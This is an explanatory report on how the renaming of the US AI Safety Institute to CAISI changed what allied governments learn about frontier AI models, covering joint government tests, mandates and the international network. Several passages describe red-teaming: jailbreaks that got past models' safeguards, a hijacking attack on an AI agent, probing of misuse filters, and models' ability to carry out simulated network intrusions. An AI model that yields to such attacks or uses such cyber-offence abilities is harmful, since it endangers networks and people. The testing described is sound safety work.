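# How the change from the US AI Safety Institute to CAISI affected what allied governments know about frontier AI

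## How allied governments learn about American AI models, and what changed in June 2025

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the part of the US government that tests advanced AI models. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it and gave it a new list of tasks, with more weight on national security and American competitiveness. Its name changed again in the autumn of 2026 to the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the title of its NIST web page, but it is still best known as CAISI.

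CAISI's work matters to other governments because most frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, come from American companies. Officials in London, Ottawa or Tokyo need to know whether such a model can break into a hospital's network or help an amateur grow a pathogen, preferably before it goes on sale. Much of that knowledge comes from the American companies that build the models and the US officials who test them.

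### Why most governments cannot look for themselves

Any government can subscribe to a released model and test it, but this shows officials only what the public gets, which is less than they need. Developers finish a model some time before they sell it, and they keep some models to themselves. Released models also have safeguards, such as refusals and filters, that stop them from giving harmful help. A tester who gets only refusals learns how well the safeguards work but very little about what the model could do without them, which is what matters if a criminal gets around the filters. If the model runs only on its developer's computers, officials need the developer's help to find this out properly.

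Developers give CAISI access to their models under voluntary agreements. In May 2026, CAISI reported in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models still unreleased, and that developers frequently supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards. Evaluators from across the US government may take part, and some of the testing can take place in classified settings. The announcement does not mention evaluators from other countries.

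Other governments could ask the companies for the same arrangement, as Britain has. The UK AI Security Institute, the testing body that Britain founded in 2023, advertises "priority access to top models" and more than 100 technical staff. This is expensive, but money doesn't fully explain who gets access. CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. CAISI presumably gets access anyway because the companies are American and want a good working relationship with their own government. A country with neither Britain's budget nor America's companies has to rely mostly on what others tell it.

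A government with the skills and hardware can test open-weight models without asking permission, because anyone can download their trained parameters. But these models trail the best closed ones, so a government that tests only open-weight models doesn't see the most advanced capabilities. When the UK institute compared cyber capabilities, it found that two recent Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier.

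### Four channels

Allied governments learn about frontier models in four ways.

- Direct testing. An allied institute runs its own tests, under an agreement with the developer or on a model that anyone can download.
- Briefings from Washington. American officials tell their counterparts what they have found, usually in confidence and at a moment of their own choosing.
- Joint work among institutes. Testers from several countries run an exercise together or compare methods, bilaterally or through the Network, a group of ten governments' AI institutes launched in November 2024.
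- Published reports. CAISI, another government's institute or a developer puts findings on a website, where an ally reads them at the same time as everyone else.

A government gets first-hand information about a model by testing it or hearing directly from its developer, and second-hand information from another government's briefings or published reports. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026, illustrates the difference. CAISI assessed the model and published the result, according to NIST, and the UK AI Security Institute ran its own cyber tests. If a minister in a third country asks how useful the model would be to a hacker, advisers who rely on CAISI's report have its conclusions, but they have to trust CAISI's choice of tasks and its judgment of how hard to push the model. British advisers can run another test to answer a follow-up question.

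Second-hand information is not always worse. American evaluators who have a model with its safeguards removed, and who may work in classified settings, could well discover more than an ally's own testers would from the version on sale. But an ally can't check an American briefing about an unreleased American model in the way it can check what CAISI wrote about GLM-5.2, by downloading the model.

A separate distinction is whether information is conditional, meaning that its arrival, timing or content depends on the priorities of the government that controls it. A confidential briefing is conditional almost by definition, while a published report is conditional only until it is published. Direct testing is the safest channel for open-weight models, but an ally can test a closed American model only as long as the company allows it and the US government does not prevent it.

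### The US AI Safety Institute

President Biden signed an executive order on AI at the end of October 2023. Within days, the U.S. Department of Commerce published *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), which announced the institute that would carry out part of the order. The announcement coincided with an international summit on AI safety in Britain. NIST would lead the institute, which would mainly evaluate the most advanced models. The institute would also help develop standards for the safety, security and testing of models and for authenticating AI-generated content, and provide environments where researchers could test for emerging risks. It would work with similar institutes "in ally and partner nations", with the British one mentioned by name, to align and coordinate their efforts.

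In May 2024 Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, set out the institute's strategy (NIST, *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*). The goals were to advance the science of AI safety, spread its practices, and support "institutions, communities, and coordination" around it. Raimondo announced the plan for a global network of institutes at the same time.

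The institute was not a regulator. Companies voluntarily let it test their models, although Biden's order as a whole combined voluntary measures with reporting requirements, as the U.S. Department of Commerce explained in *Department of Commerce to Undertake Key Responsibilities*. The institute also gathered a consortium on AI safety, which had approximately 280 members by late 2024, according to the department.

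The US AI Safety Institute already had national security duties before it became CAISI. A Biden-era security memorandum, quoted in Wccftech's *Biden Admin Releases Sweeping Set Of Actions To Protect AI Misuse*, directed the institute to test at least two models for their ability to aid cyberattacks and speed up the development of biological or chemical weapons. The institute also had to check whether a model could act maliciously on its own or automate the development of other models with the same abilities.

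At first, the institute was friendly to allies but had only modest obligations to them. Its founders had promised to coordinate with allies, but not to give them test results. Because the companies took part voluntarily, the institute probably could not have promised those results on its own authority.

### Lutnick's six tasks

Lutnick announced the reform on 3 June 2025 in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). After complaining about censorship and regulation in the name of national security, he said, "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards." This is an odd charge, because the institute's standards were voluntary. The list of tasks that followed is more informative and can be compared with the earlier mandate clause by clause.

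1. CAISI works with the rest of NIST on guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and helps industry to develop voluntary standards. The old institute had the same job for "safety, security, and testing". The word "safety" has gone, and so has the work on authenticating AI-generated content.

2. CAISI makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". This is the old testing programme, and it survived nearly whole. The autonomous behaviour in Biden's memorandum is missing from the examples, although "such as" leaves CAISI free to test for it.

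3. CAISI assesses the capabilities of American and adversary systems, the adoption of foreign ones, and the state of international competition in AI. Neither the founding announcement nor the three goals of 2024 contained anything like this.

4. CAISI looks for security vulnerabilities and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' systems, including backdoors, which are hidden ways into a system or hidden triggers for bad behaviour. This too is new as a stated task.

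5. CAISI coordinates with the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, with the White House science office and with the intelligence agencies. Cooperation across government was part of the plan in 2023 as well, but Raimondo had then spoken of working "in lockstep with our international partners and allies" in the same sentence. Lutnick added a link to BIS, the Commerce bureau that administers export controls.

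6. CAISI represents American interests abroad, "to guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". With its NIST colleagues it is also to "ensure U.S. dominance of international AI standards". The corresponding task in 2023 was the coordination with allied institutes.

Lutnick's list does not mention allies. It describes other countries as adversaries, makers of foreign systems, and governments that might over-regulate American products. Many of the governments best placed to regulate American AI are allies, so the clause on over-regulation gives CAISI a duty to resist rules from governments it would naturally test models with.

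These duties could directly affect what allies learn. Suppose a test shows that an American model gives real help with a cyberattack. An allied security service would want the result so it could prepare its defences, but a regulator in the same country could use it as grounds for restricting the model. CAISI's officials must both test models and ward off foreign regulation, so they have a reason to consider who sees such a result. On paper, the old institute's staff had no such reason. The standards aim creates a similar incentive, since an ally that shares methods with CAISI may also be competing with it over whose methods become the international norm. This is an argument from incentives, and the mandate's text is not evidence that anyone acted on them.

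CAISI can still cooperate extensively with allies, even though its list of tasks does not mention them. If it publishes what it finds about adversaries' systems, allies might even have more to read than before. That work would probably reveal most about open-weight models, which include many of the leading Chinese ones and which a capable ally could already test for itself. Smaller governments without testing staff would still benefit. The new mandate offers allies nothing on unreleased American models, where every ally is most dependent.

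Writing a month after the announcement, Paulo Carvao (2025) interpreted the renaming as a shift in AI governance from long-term risk mitigation and public accountability to innovation, speed and global competitiveness. This is a fair description of what Lutnick added, but it understates what he kept. The body stayed inside NIST, its agreements stayed voluntary, and it went on testing for much the same cyber, biological and chemical dangers.

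### What the AI Action Plan added

Seven weeks later, on 23 July, the White House published its general strategy, *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), which gave CAISI many more tasks. The plan, archived in full in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), calls for CAISI to study frontier models from China for alignment with Communist Party talking points and censorship, and to publish the evaluations "as appropriate". Under the plan, CAISI would also help write guidelines for federal agencies to evaluate AI systems themselves, convene agencies and researchers at least twice a year to share what they had learned, and collaborate with the Pentagon's research agency on making models easier to interpret, control and defend against attack.

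The plan also confirmed the core of CAISI's testing work, which was to partner with frontier developers to evaluate the national security risks of their models, as Cybersecurity Dive reported. CAISI was also to work with the AI and cybersecurity industries to prepare incident response teams for AI.

The plan's most interesting item for allies is the White House's call for American agencies to "prioritize, collect, and distribute intelligence" on foreign frontier AI projects with possible national security implications. CAISI is one of the participants, along with the intelligence agencies, the Energy Department, the National Security Council and the White House science office. The item names no foreign recipient. Read literally, "foreign" covers projects in allied cities such as Paris or London as well as those in Beijing. The plan thus drew CAISI closer to intelligence work, in which governments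 have long shared information with allies, but always at the discretion of whoever owns it.

Publishing the evaluations was also optional. Lutnick's statement requires CAISI to evaluate models but not to publish the results, and the plan's phrase "as appropriate" lets the administration decide.

### Britain had moved first

Britain had renamed its own institute four months before the American change in June 2025, so dropping "safety" from the name was not a purely American move. Peter Kyle (2025), then technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute, and explained the decision in a letter to a parliamentary committee ten days later. Kyle wrote that the new name better reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such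 as fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech, which Kyle left to other programmes in the same department.

Much of this resembles what Lutnick did in June, but the British version differs in two ways that matter for information. Kyle allowed that danger might come from the models themselves as well as from malicious users, and told the institute to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed". In his statement to Parliament on the day of the letter, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), he also promised that the institute's research "will be shared with our allies". A government can evidently move its focus from safety to security and still intend to share research with allies. If allied governments lost information after June 2025, the emphasis on security is unlikely to be the reason.

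### Name, mandate and decisions made elsewhere

In late September 2026, President Trump ordered a change of vocabulary from "artificial intelligence" to "super intelligence" (Leong, 2026, *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence*). NIST's general page on AI, which dates from 2017, is now titled *Super intelligence* (NIST, 2017) and was last modified on 30 September 2026. By November the new term was in use across the federal government, although some experts thought it more aspirational than accurate (Terrill, 2026, *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*). CAISI got its longer name as part of the same change. Its six tasks on NIST's page are still the ones Lutnick set in June 2025, except that "SI" replaces "AI" and "NIST staff" replaces the Information Technology Laboratory, a division of NIST. An ally reading that page would see that the name had changed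 but the mandate had not. This is close to a controlled test of what a name does by itself, which June 2025 could not provide because the name and the mandate changed together and the effects of one could easily be credited to the other.

Trump, rather than CAISI, decided how long before release the government would ask for access to advanced models. In June 2026 he signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity that asked for a month, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The length of that window affects how early American officials see a model, and so how early they could tell anyone else about it.

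By the autumn, the separation between CAISI and the White House was becoming less clear. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the news site The Information, described a plan to move three senior CAISI officials there. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, who heads its cybersecurity policy office, the Office of the National Cyber Director. Lutnick had reportedly invited Kratsios and Cairncross to co-manage CAISI about six months earlier. A White House official gave coordination problems with the Commerce Department as the reason for the planned move.

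In November, the Associated Press report carried by ABC News added that, according to two anonymous former officials, CAISI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. CAISI had no permanent director, after one had lasted days and the next a few months. It had also stopped publishing its research, and members of Congress had been asking why since August. Some critics feared that the White House might alter or mute its findings to suit the industry, while others thought that closeness to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The halt in publication, which the six tasks neither required nor prevented, closes the only source of information that allies can use without permission.

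Whether allies can regain lost information depends on why they lost it. If the mandate is the cause, a future commerce secretary could fix the problem with a new statement. If the cause is a White House decision about a particular model, good relations with the testers at NIST may not help.

Between 2024 and December 2026, there were seven episodes in which allied governments either obtained information about frontier AI or found their access in question. They involve testing, diplomacy, export controls and one secret about cryptography. Each raises the question of whether allies learned less than before June 2025, or learned things later or on different terms. The amount, timing and terms can change independently. For example, a government might receive more information than it used to and still be worse off if it now gets as a favour what its own testers once found out.

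## Government tests of unreleased American models, 2024 to May 2026

The US AI Safety Institute announced its first agreements with AI developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, on 29 August 2024. Each company signed a memorandum of understanding that would give the institute its major new models before and after their public release. The two sides would also research how to measure the models' capabilities and risks, and how to reduce the risks. According to the announcement, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute planned to suggest safety improvements to the companies "in close collaboration with its partners at the U.K. AI Safety Institute". Britain was therefore included from the start, and the announcement mentions no other country.

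### Two joint tests in late 2024

Anthropic released an upgraded version of its model Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 22 October 2024. Both institutes had tested it during a limited period beforehand and had given Anthropic their findings before the release. Four weeks after the release they published a summary, US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, and a technical report, US AISI and UK AISI (2024). (US AISI and UK AISI were the institutes' own abbreviations.)

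Although they called the exercise joint, the institutes ran separate tests on the same four subjects.

- Biology. The Americans asked multiple-choice questions about research tasks. The model mostly scored well below human experts, but sometimes beat them when it could use bioinformatics software. The British tested biology too and withheld their findings.
- Cyber. Both used challenges in which a model has to break into a system. The American set had 40 challenges, all public. The British set had 47, of which the institute or its partners had developed 32 privately.
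- Software and AI development. The Americans had the model try to improve other machine-learning models, on a scale where 100% meant the most that humans had managed. The British used private tasks in software engineering and general reasoning.
- Safeguards. Both institutes tried jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to make a model answer requests it should refuse. The Americans got past the safeguards in most cases with jailbreaks that anyone could find online. The British added some of their own and also got through routinely.

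The second test covered OpenAI's o1, which was released on 5 December 2024. US AISI and UK AISI published their results 13 days later in *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. They dropped safeguards and kept the other three subjects. US AISI had help from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency on cyber, and from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security on biology. UK AISI again withheld its biology findings.

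The main scores were as follows. The comparison models were other recent ones from the same two companies.

| Test | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: 40 public cyber challenges | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| UK: "apprentice"-level cyber tasks | 36% | 29% | 46% (36% in the summary) | 46% |
| US: improving machine-learning models | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
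| UK: software engineering | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| UK: general reasoning | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

These figures have only historical interest now, but they show how much a government that took no part in the tests could learn from the reports. The full report on o1, by US AISI and UK AISI (2024), explains the scoring. In the American cyber test, each model had ten attempts at each challenge and could send up to 100 messages per attempt. o1 solved 45% of the challenges at least once in ten attempts, and its average success rate on a single attempt was 35%. The 45% figure is probably the better guide to danger, because an attacker can usually try again.

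The results were also imprecise. The institutes calculated the margin of error by dividing the spread of the scores across tasks by the square root of one less than the number of tasks. For o1's score of 45% on 40 challenges, this comes to about eight percentage points either way, which is nearly as large as o1's lead over the next model. The results on individual challenges are more persuasive than the average, because o1 solved every challenge that any comparison model solved, plus three cryptography challenges that none of them solved. The institutes also thought they might have underestimated o1, because they tested an early version that was bad at using software tools and they spent much less on each task than a human expert would have cost.

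Readers outside the two institutes could easily misread the British numbers. The summary on NIST's website gives o1 36% on the apprentice-level tasks, ten points behind the best comparison model, while the technical report gives both models 46%. Scores in the o1 report also can't be compared directly with those in the earlier Claude report. The four models in the Claude test, including Claude, became the comparison models for o1, and their best score on the apprentice tasks rose from 36% in November to 46% in December. Presumably the British had changed their set-up or their scoring in between. They would have known which, but an official in Ottawa with only the two summaries might have concluded that the older models had improved.

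The method was probably the most useful part for outsiders. The report described how the evaluators set up the model and which tools they gave it, so officials in Canada or Japan could have downloaded the public cyber challenges, paid for access to o1 and repeated the American half of the test. They could not have repeated the British half, which relied largely on private tasks. They also got no early warning, because both reports appeared after the models had gone on sale. A minister would probably have asked first whether o1 was safe to release, but the institutes expressly declined to judge that.

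### Testing continued without joint reports

The o1 report appears to be the last that the two institutes published together on an American model. NIST's list of releases from the US institute and CAISI has no later one, though it runs up to an evaluation of a Chinese model that CAISI tested in April 2026. The gap therefore began about six months before Lutnick turned the institute into CAISI. The new mandate cannot explain those first months, although the change of administration in January 2025 might. The two institutes had also published only two such reports, within two months, which is little evidence that they had a policy of publishing.

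Testing continued after the renaming, and the access became deeper. OpenAI and Anthropic both described their work with CAISI and UK AISI on 12 September 2025, three months after the change of name. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure* (2025), CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses websites and software on a customer's behalf, and attacked the released version in July. Its testers found two previously unknown vulnerabilities and combined them with a way of hijacking the agent. The attack worked about 50% of the time, and let them take control of the computer the agent was using and impersonate the customer on other sites. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

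From May 2025 the British tried to get around OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, both released that summer. OpenAI gave them unreleased versions of the safeguards, models with some of the guardrails removed, and its internal policy on biological misuse. It also let them read the reasoning of the models it uses to monitor conversations. The two teams met about once a week, and the British filed more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports.

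Before release, the two institutes each tested several versions of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, filters that detect and block jailbreaks, on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) lists what the company provided: models with every level of protection from none to full, documents on how the safeguards worked and where they had failed, and the filters' live scores. The teams were in contact every day at critical times.

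Two weeks later, CAISI (2025) said in a short notice that it had completed the research behind both posts "in partnership with the UK AI Security Institute". AISI called the collaboration successful in *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* and said it hoped to continue it. British testers therefore kept their first-hand access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's unreleased systems after the American institute changed its name. In some respects they had more access than in 2024, when the published tests describe a single limited period of access to each model.

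Other allies had less published information in 2025 than in 2024, when they could consult a government report with methods, scores and error bars. In 2025 they had two blog posts by the companies that made the products, and two short government notices that referred readers to those posts. The posts give much more information about flaws that the companies had fixed than about what malicious users could do with the models. Even the British institute's opinion that OpenAI's safeguards had become substantially stronger reached the public through OpenAI.

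Part of this has an innocent explanation. Months of finding and fixing vulnerabilities don't lead to a report as naturally as a single test of a finished model does, and publishing the vulnerabilities too early would be reckless. OpenAI argued that such continuing work can achieve more than one-off tests before release, which may well be true for the safety of the product. But a government outside the arrangement gets hardly any information from this work, even though it gets a safer product.

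The two institutes published together again on 23 July 2026, this time on a Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes American models only for comparison. The evaluators switched off the system-level safeguards on the closed American models to measure the most they could do. The most capable ones completed an average of 28.5 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company's network, and on a test of 41 software vulnerabilities they achieved the most serious kind of exploit in about 20 cases. These results would be useful to an ally with no access of its own, though they were a by-product of American interest in a Chinese competitor.

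### The agreements of May 2026

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which brought the number of American developers with such agreements to at least five. It said it had renegotiated earlier partnerships to reflect Lutnick's directives and the AI Action Plan. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, a spokesperson said the 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic were continuing and also "reflect updated MOUs".

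CAISI did not publish a comparison of the old and new terms, so outsiders have to compare the announcements. The 2024 announcement promised research on safety risks and named the British institute as a partner in giving feedback. The 2026 announcement, as NIST published it, refers to national security and "the state of international AI competition" and names no foreign partner. This doesn't prove that the new agreements restrict sharing with Britain. Less than three months later, CAISI and the British institute produced the Kimi K3 report, which included results from American models with their safeguards off. But the 2026 announcement gives no ally the general public assurance that the 2024 announcement gave Britain.

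Three features of CAISI's testing make its knowledge more valuable and also harder to pass on.

Developers often give testers models with reduced or removed safeguards, as OpenAI did for the British. A detailed report on such a test could show a hostile reader what to expect from a jailbroken model, which is a good reason to keep some of it confidential.

The agreements also support testing in classified settings. CAISI's mandate is to lead unclassified evaluations, so the classified work presumably serves the defence and intelligence agencies that take part. There, evaluators can compare a model's answers with weapons knowledge that they could not put in a public test. To receive the results, an ally would need officials with the right clearances and permission from the agency that owns the secrets. Britain, Canada and Australia have shared intelligence with the United States for decades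 and could probably arrange this more easily than most. It would be harder for an institute staffed by academics in a country without such ties.

The third feature is the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts on AI and national security from several American agencies. CAISI convenes it, and evaluators from across the government use it to give regular feedback. Four other agencies had already helped with the testing of o1 in 2024, but the British institute was testing that model too, and the results went into a joint public report. The announcement of the current arrangement mentions no equivalent of the Taskforce for allies.

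CAISI's May total of more than 40 evaluations is hard to interpret because CAISI did not say whether the total included tests from before June 2025, or whether it counted several tests of one model separately.

CAISI appears to have published nothing with an American model as the main subject. NIST released CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek's models in September 2025. Later reports covered Kimi K2 Thinking, which CAISI compared with an earlier DeepSeek model, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which CAISI (2026) tested in April. A report on GLM-5.2 and a joint report on Kimi K3 followed in July 2026. All five publications are about Chinese models. If the 40 include the two joint tests of 2024, the public has seen two of them, both from the US AI Safety Institute.

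American politicians have paid more attention to CAISI's public work on China than to its lack of a comparable series of reports on American models. In June, Senator Budd's office (2026) released a letter praising CAISI for showing publicly how Chinese models compared with American ones. In August, Representative Khanna (2026) complained that CAISI had stopped publishing certain results about Chinese models and propaganda.

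### Britain's report on Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but kept it from the public because the company feared that the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. The UK AI Security Institute published its own evaluation six days later, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). This gave readers abroad a government's assessment of a model that they could not buy. In 2024, such assessments had come out two and four weeks after the models went on sale.

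AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. One was a harder version of the 2024 challenges, in which a model finds and exploits a weakness to retrieve a hidden "flag". Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

The other was a simulated attack on a company's network, which the institute calls "The Last Ones". A model starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps, from exploring it to taking full control. The institute estimated that this would take a human about 20 hours. Unlike individual challenges, the simulation tests whether a model can use what it learned on one machine to attack the next and recover from its mistakes, as a real attacker must. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in three of its ten attempts, and averaged 22 steps. The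 next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

The institute said that its simulated network had no defenders and that the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The result therefore showed that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended company networks once it was inside, but not whether it could attack well-defended ones. The model failed on a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which involves industrial control systems. The institute warned against treating this as reassuring, because the model had got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part. It also expected better results with more computing, since performance was still rising at the limit of 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes).

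The caution was soon justified. In May the institute tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and "Cooling Tower" in three of ten (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). If an ally had based its plans for power stations on the April result, those plans would have been out of date within about a month. Any published report has this weakness, which is why continuing access is more useful than a single test.

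On 15 April, eight days after Anthropic's announcement, Britain's technology secretary and security minister used the findings in an open letter to business leaders. *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026) said that Mythos was substantially better at cyber offence than any model the institute had assessed before. It also said that frontier capabilities were now doubling every four months, compared with an earlier figure of eight months. At that rate, they would grow eightfold in a year instead of just under threefold. The letter doesn't explain what is doubling, so the figure is more useful as a warning than as a forecast.

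The ministers advised boards to discuss cyber risk regularly, and companies to get certified under the government's basic security scheme and sign up for free warnings from the National Cyber Security Centre. This was ordinary advice that required no secret knowledge of Mythos. But the ministers could cite their own officials' tests as the reason for acting now, without relying on Anthropic's description of its product or waiting for a briefing from Washington.

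### Who else had access

The New York Times reported in May that no other foreign government body had access to Mythos Preview for safety testing. Australia, Canada, France, India, Japan and Singapore all have similar institutes, but this did not secure them access. These countries' independent government evidence on the model consisted of the British report and anything the British or American government told them privately. There is no public record of which of them based decisions on the British report. The New York Times reported only that security experts cited the findings widely.

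The British report gave these governments only second-hand information, as an American one would have, and they could not test the model on a network like those in their own hospitals. The British institute also keeps much of its research private, sharing it only with certain government agencies and companies. Britain has not always been more open than the United States, since in 2024 its institute twice withheld its biology results while the Americans published theirs.

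Britain's own knowledge is also incomplete. Its researchers do not learn how companies train their leading models, and they have no legal power to demand access. Anthropic let them test Mythos Preview but could presumably have refused.

### More knowledge in Washington, and who gets to see it

The American changes may have benefited allied governments. By May 2026 CAISI had agreements with five leading developers, while the US AI Safety Institute had started with two. CAISI was also testing models that lacked safeguards, alongside experts from the security agencies. This work could give the US government more information to share with allies, including warnings of dangers that none of them could have found alone. It could give those warnings in confidential briefings, so the lack of published reports does not show that allies heard nothing. Britain, at least, continued to work with CAISI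 throughout.

The less hopeful interpretation is that American knowledge has moved to where allies cannot see it. Much of the evidence for this dates from after the May agreements. In July 2026, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* argued that CAISI had the right expertise but that the administration had sidelined it, giving it only a peripheral role in that summer's decisions to restrict or delay American models. If so, even an allied institute's excellent contacts at CAISI might know very little about what the government will do with a model, despite knowing a great deal about the model itself.

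Whitford (2026), in *Transparency concerns plague AI assessment work in US*, reported that American technology companies and policy groups were also worried about their government's lack of openness. The article described an apparent lack of coordination between civilian and intelligence agencies. If the US government had not settled which agency was in charge, an ally would find it hard to know whom to ask.

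The hopeful argument is about information the US government could share with allies, but there is little public evidence that it has shared it with anyone except Britain. The pessimistic argument fits the public record better, but "moved" exaggerates how much allies could see before. Under the old institute, governments other than Britain's got two reports on American models, both after release. They lost this small, recent source of information before the institute became CAISI. Afterwards, the US government accumulated more information that it did not publish.

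The consequences also differ greatly between allies. Up to May 2026 Britain could test the most important American models itself and compare findings with CAISI, so it lost little if anything. Canada, Japan and the other allies depended more than before on what Britain chose to publish, and Britain depended on the companies' consent and on the US government not objecting. Later in 2026 the US government put pressure on that arrangement, first with an export order and then with a request to keep new models from British testers.

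Allies also found it difficult to make specific requests for test results. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). An official in Tokyo who wanted the results for a particular model could not look up when in its development the Americans would test it, or which agency would hold the results.

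## The renaming of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes

Japan and the United States both belong to the Network, so an official in Tokyo could also have asked for test results through it. Two of its ten members, the United States and Britain, regularly test unreleased American models, and the other eight have good reason to want the findings. In December 2025 the Network dropped the word "safety" from its name. Whether the other eight lost anything as a result depends on what they had been getting through the Network before.

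### From Seoul to San Francisco

Ten countries and the European Union proposed the Network at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. Their declaration, *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (UK government, 2024), lists steps the signatories might take together, such as monitoring AI incidents, exchanging tests and datasets, and sharing information about models' capabilities, limitations and risks "as appropriate".

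The members launched the Network on 21 November 2024, during a two-day meeting in San Francisco. They were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany and Italy had backed the Seoul statement but did not join as individual members. Kenya joined without having signed the statement.

The US Commerce and State Departments hosted the meeting, and the US AI Safety Institute became the Network's first chair, according to NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International Network*. Governments and foundations pledged more than $11 million for research on the risks of AI-generated content, including $3.8 million from the American aid agency USAID. The members also agreed on principles for assessing the risks of advanced AI, including that assessments should be transparent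 and reproducible.

In the same fact sheet, NIST announced the TRAINS Taskforce, a purely American group for national security testing. The US government therefore set up the taskforce at the same time as an international forum, and gave the taskforce the more sensitive work.

In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) chose four areas of work: research, testing, guidance and the inclusion of countries at all levels of development. Members planned to share the most relevant research results "as appropriate", and their work on testing "may include" joint exercises and sharing results from domestic evaluations, also "as appropriate". Domestic evaluations include American tests of unreleased models, so the members had allowed for the sharing that would have helped Tokyo most. But each government kept the right to decide what was appropriate, and none promised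 to share any particular result.

### What the members tested together

The Network has published three joint exercises. In October and November 2024, the US, British and Singaporean institutes ran a pilot on Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) released the results just before the launch. The tests were all public and consisted of school maths problems, reading-comprehension questions that sometimes had no answer, and questions in 14 languages. The Network acknowledged that the first two were probably too easy to tell good models apart. This didn't matter much, because the aim was to find out whether three governments that tested the same model would get the same result.

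The institutes got different scores when they tested the same model. On the maths problems, Singapore's testers got 89.9% and the Americans 96.4%, although both had shown the model the same eight worked examples. The institutes exchanged code and transcripts, and traced the gap to how their software picked the final answer out of a response and how much text they let the model write. After the corrections, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%. On reading comprehension, the model scored 82.7 out of 100 in the American test, 77.5 in Singapore's and 73.3 in the British one. The Americans had spent more time on their instructions and had the model reason step by step.

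The British and American scores for one model on the same public test differed by more than nine points because of choices that a short summary would probably leave out, which is a reason for caution when relying on second-hand information.

Only the Americans ran the questions in 14 languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. This gap suggested a task that suited the Network, because its members had native speakers.

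Nine members took part in the next exercise, which tested whether safeguards work in other languages, but the United States did not. Singapore, Japan and Britain led the work, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (10 February 2025). *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps.

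1. The institutes translated English prompts into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaks, and the exercise required more than 6,000 new translations.

2. Singapore's institute put the prompts to two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. Australia and Japan repeated the Mandarin and Japanese tests to see whether a different computing set-up changed the results.

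3. A third model graded the answers, and staff who knew the languages graded them too. Where they disagreed, the human verdict counted.

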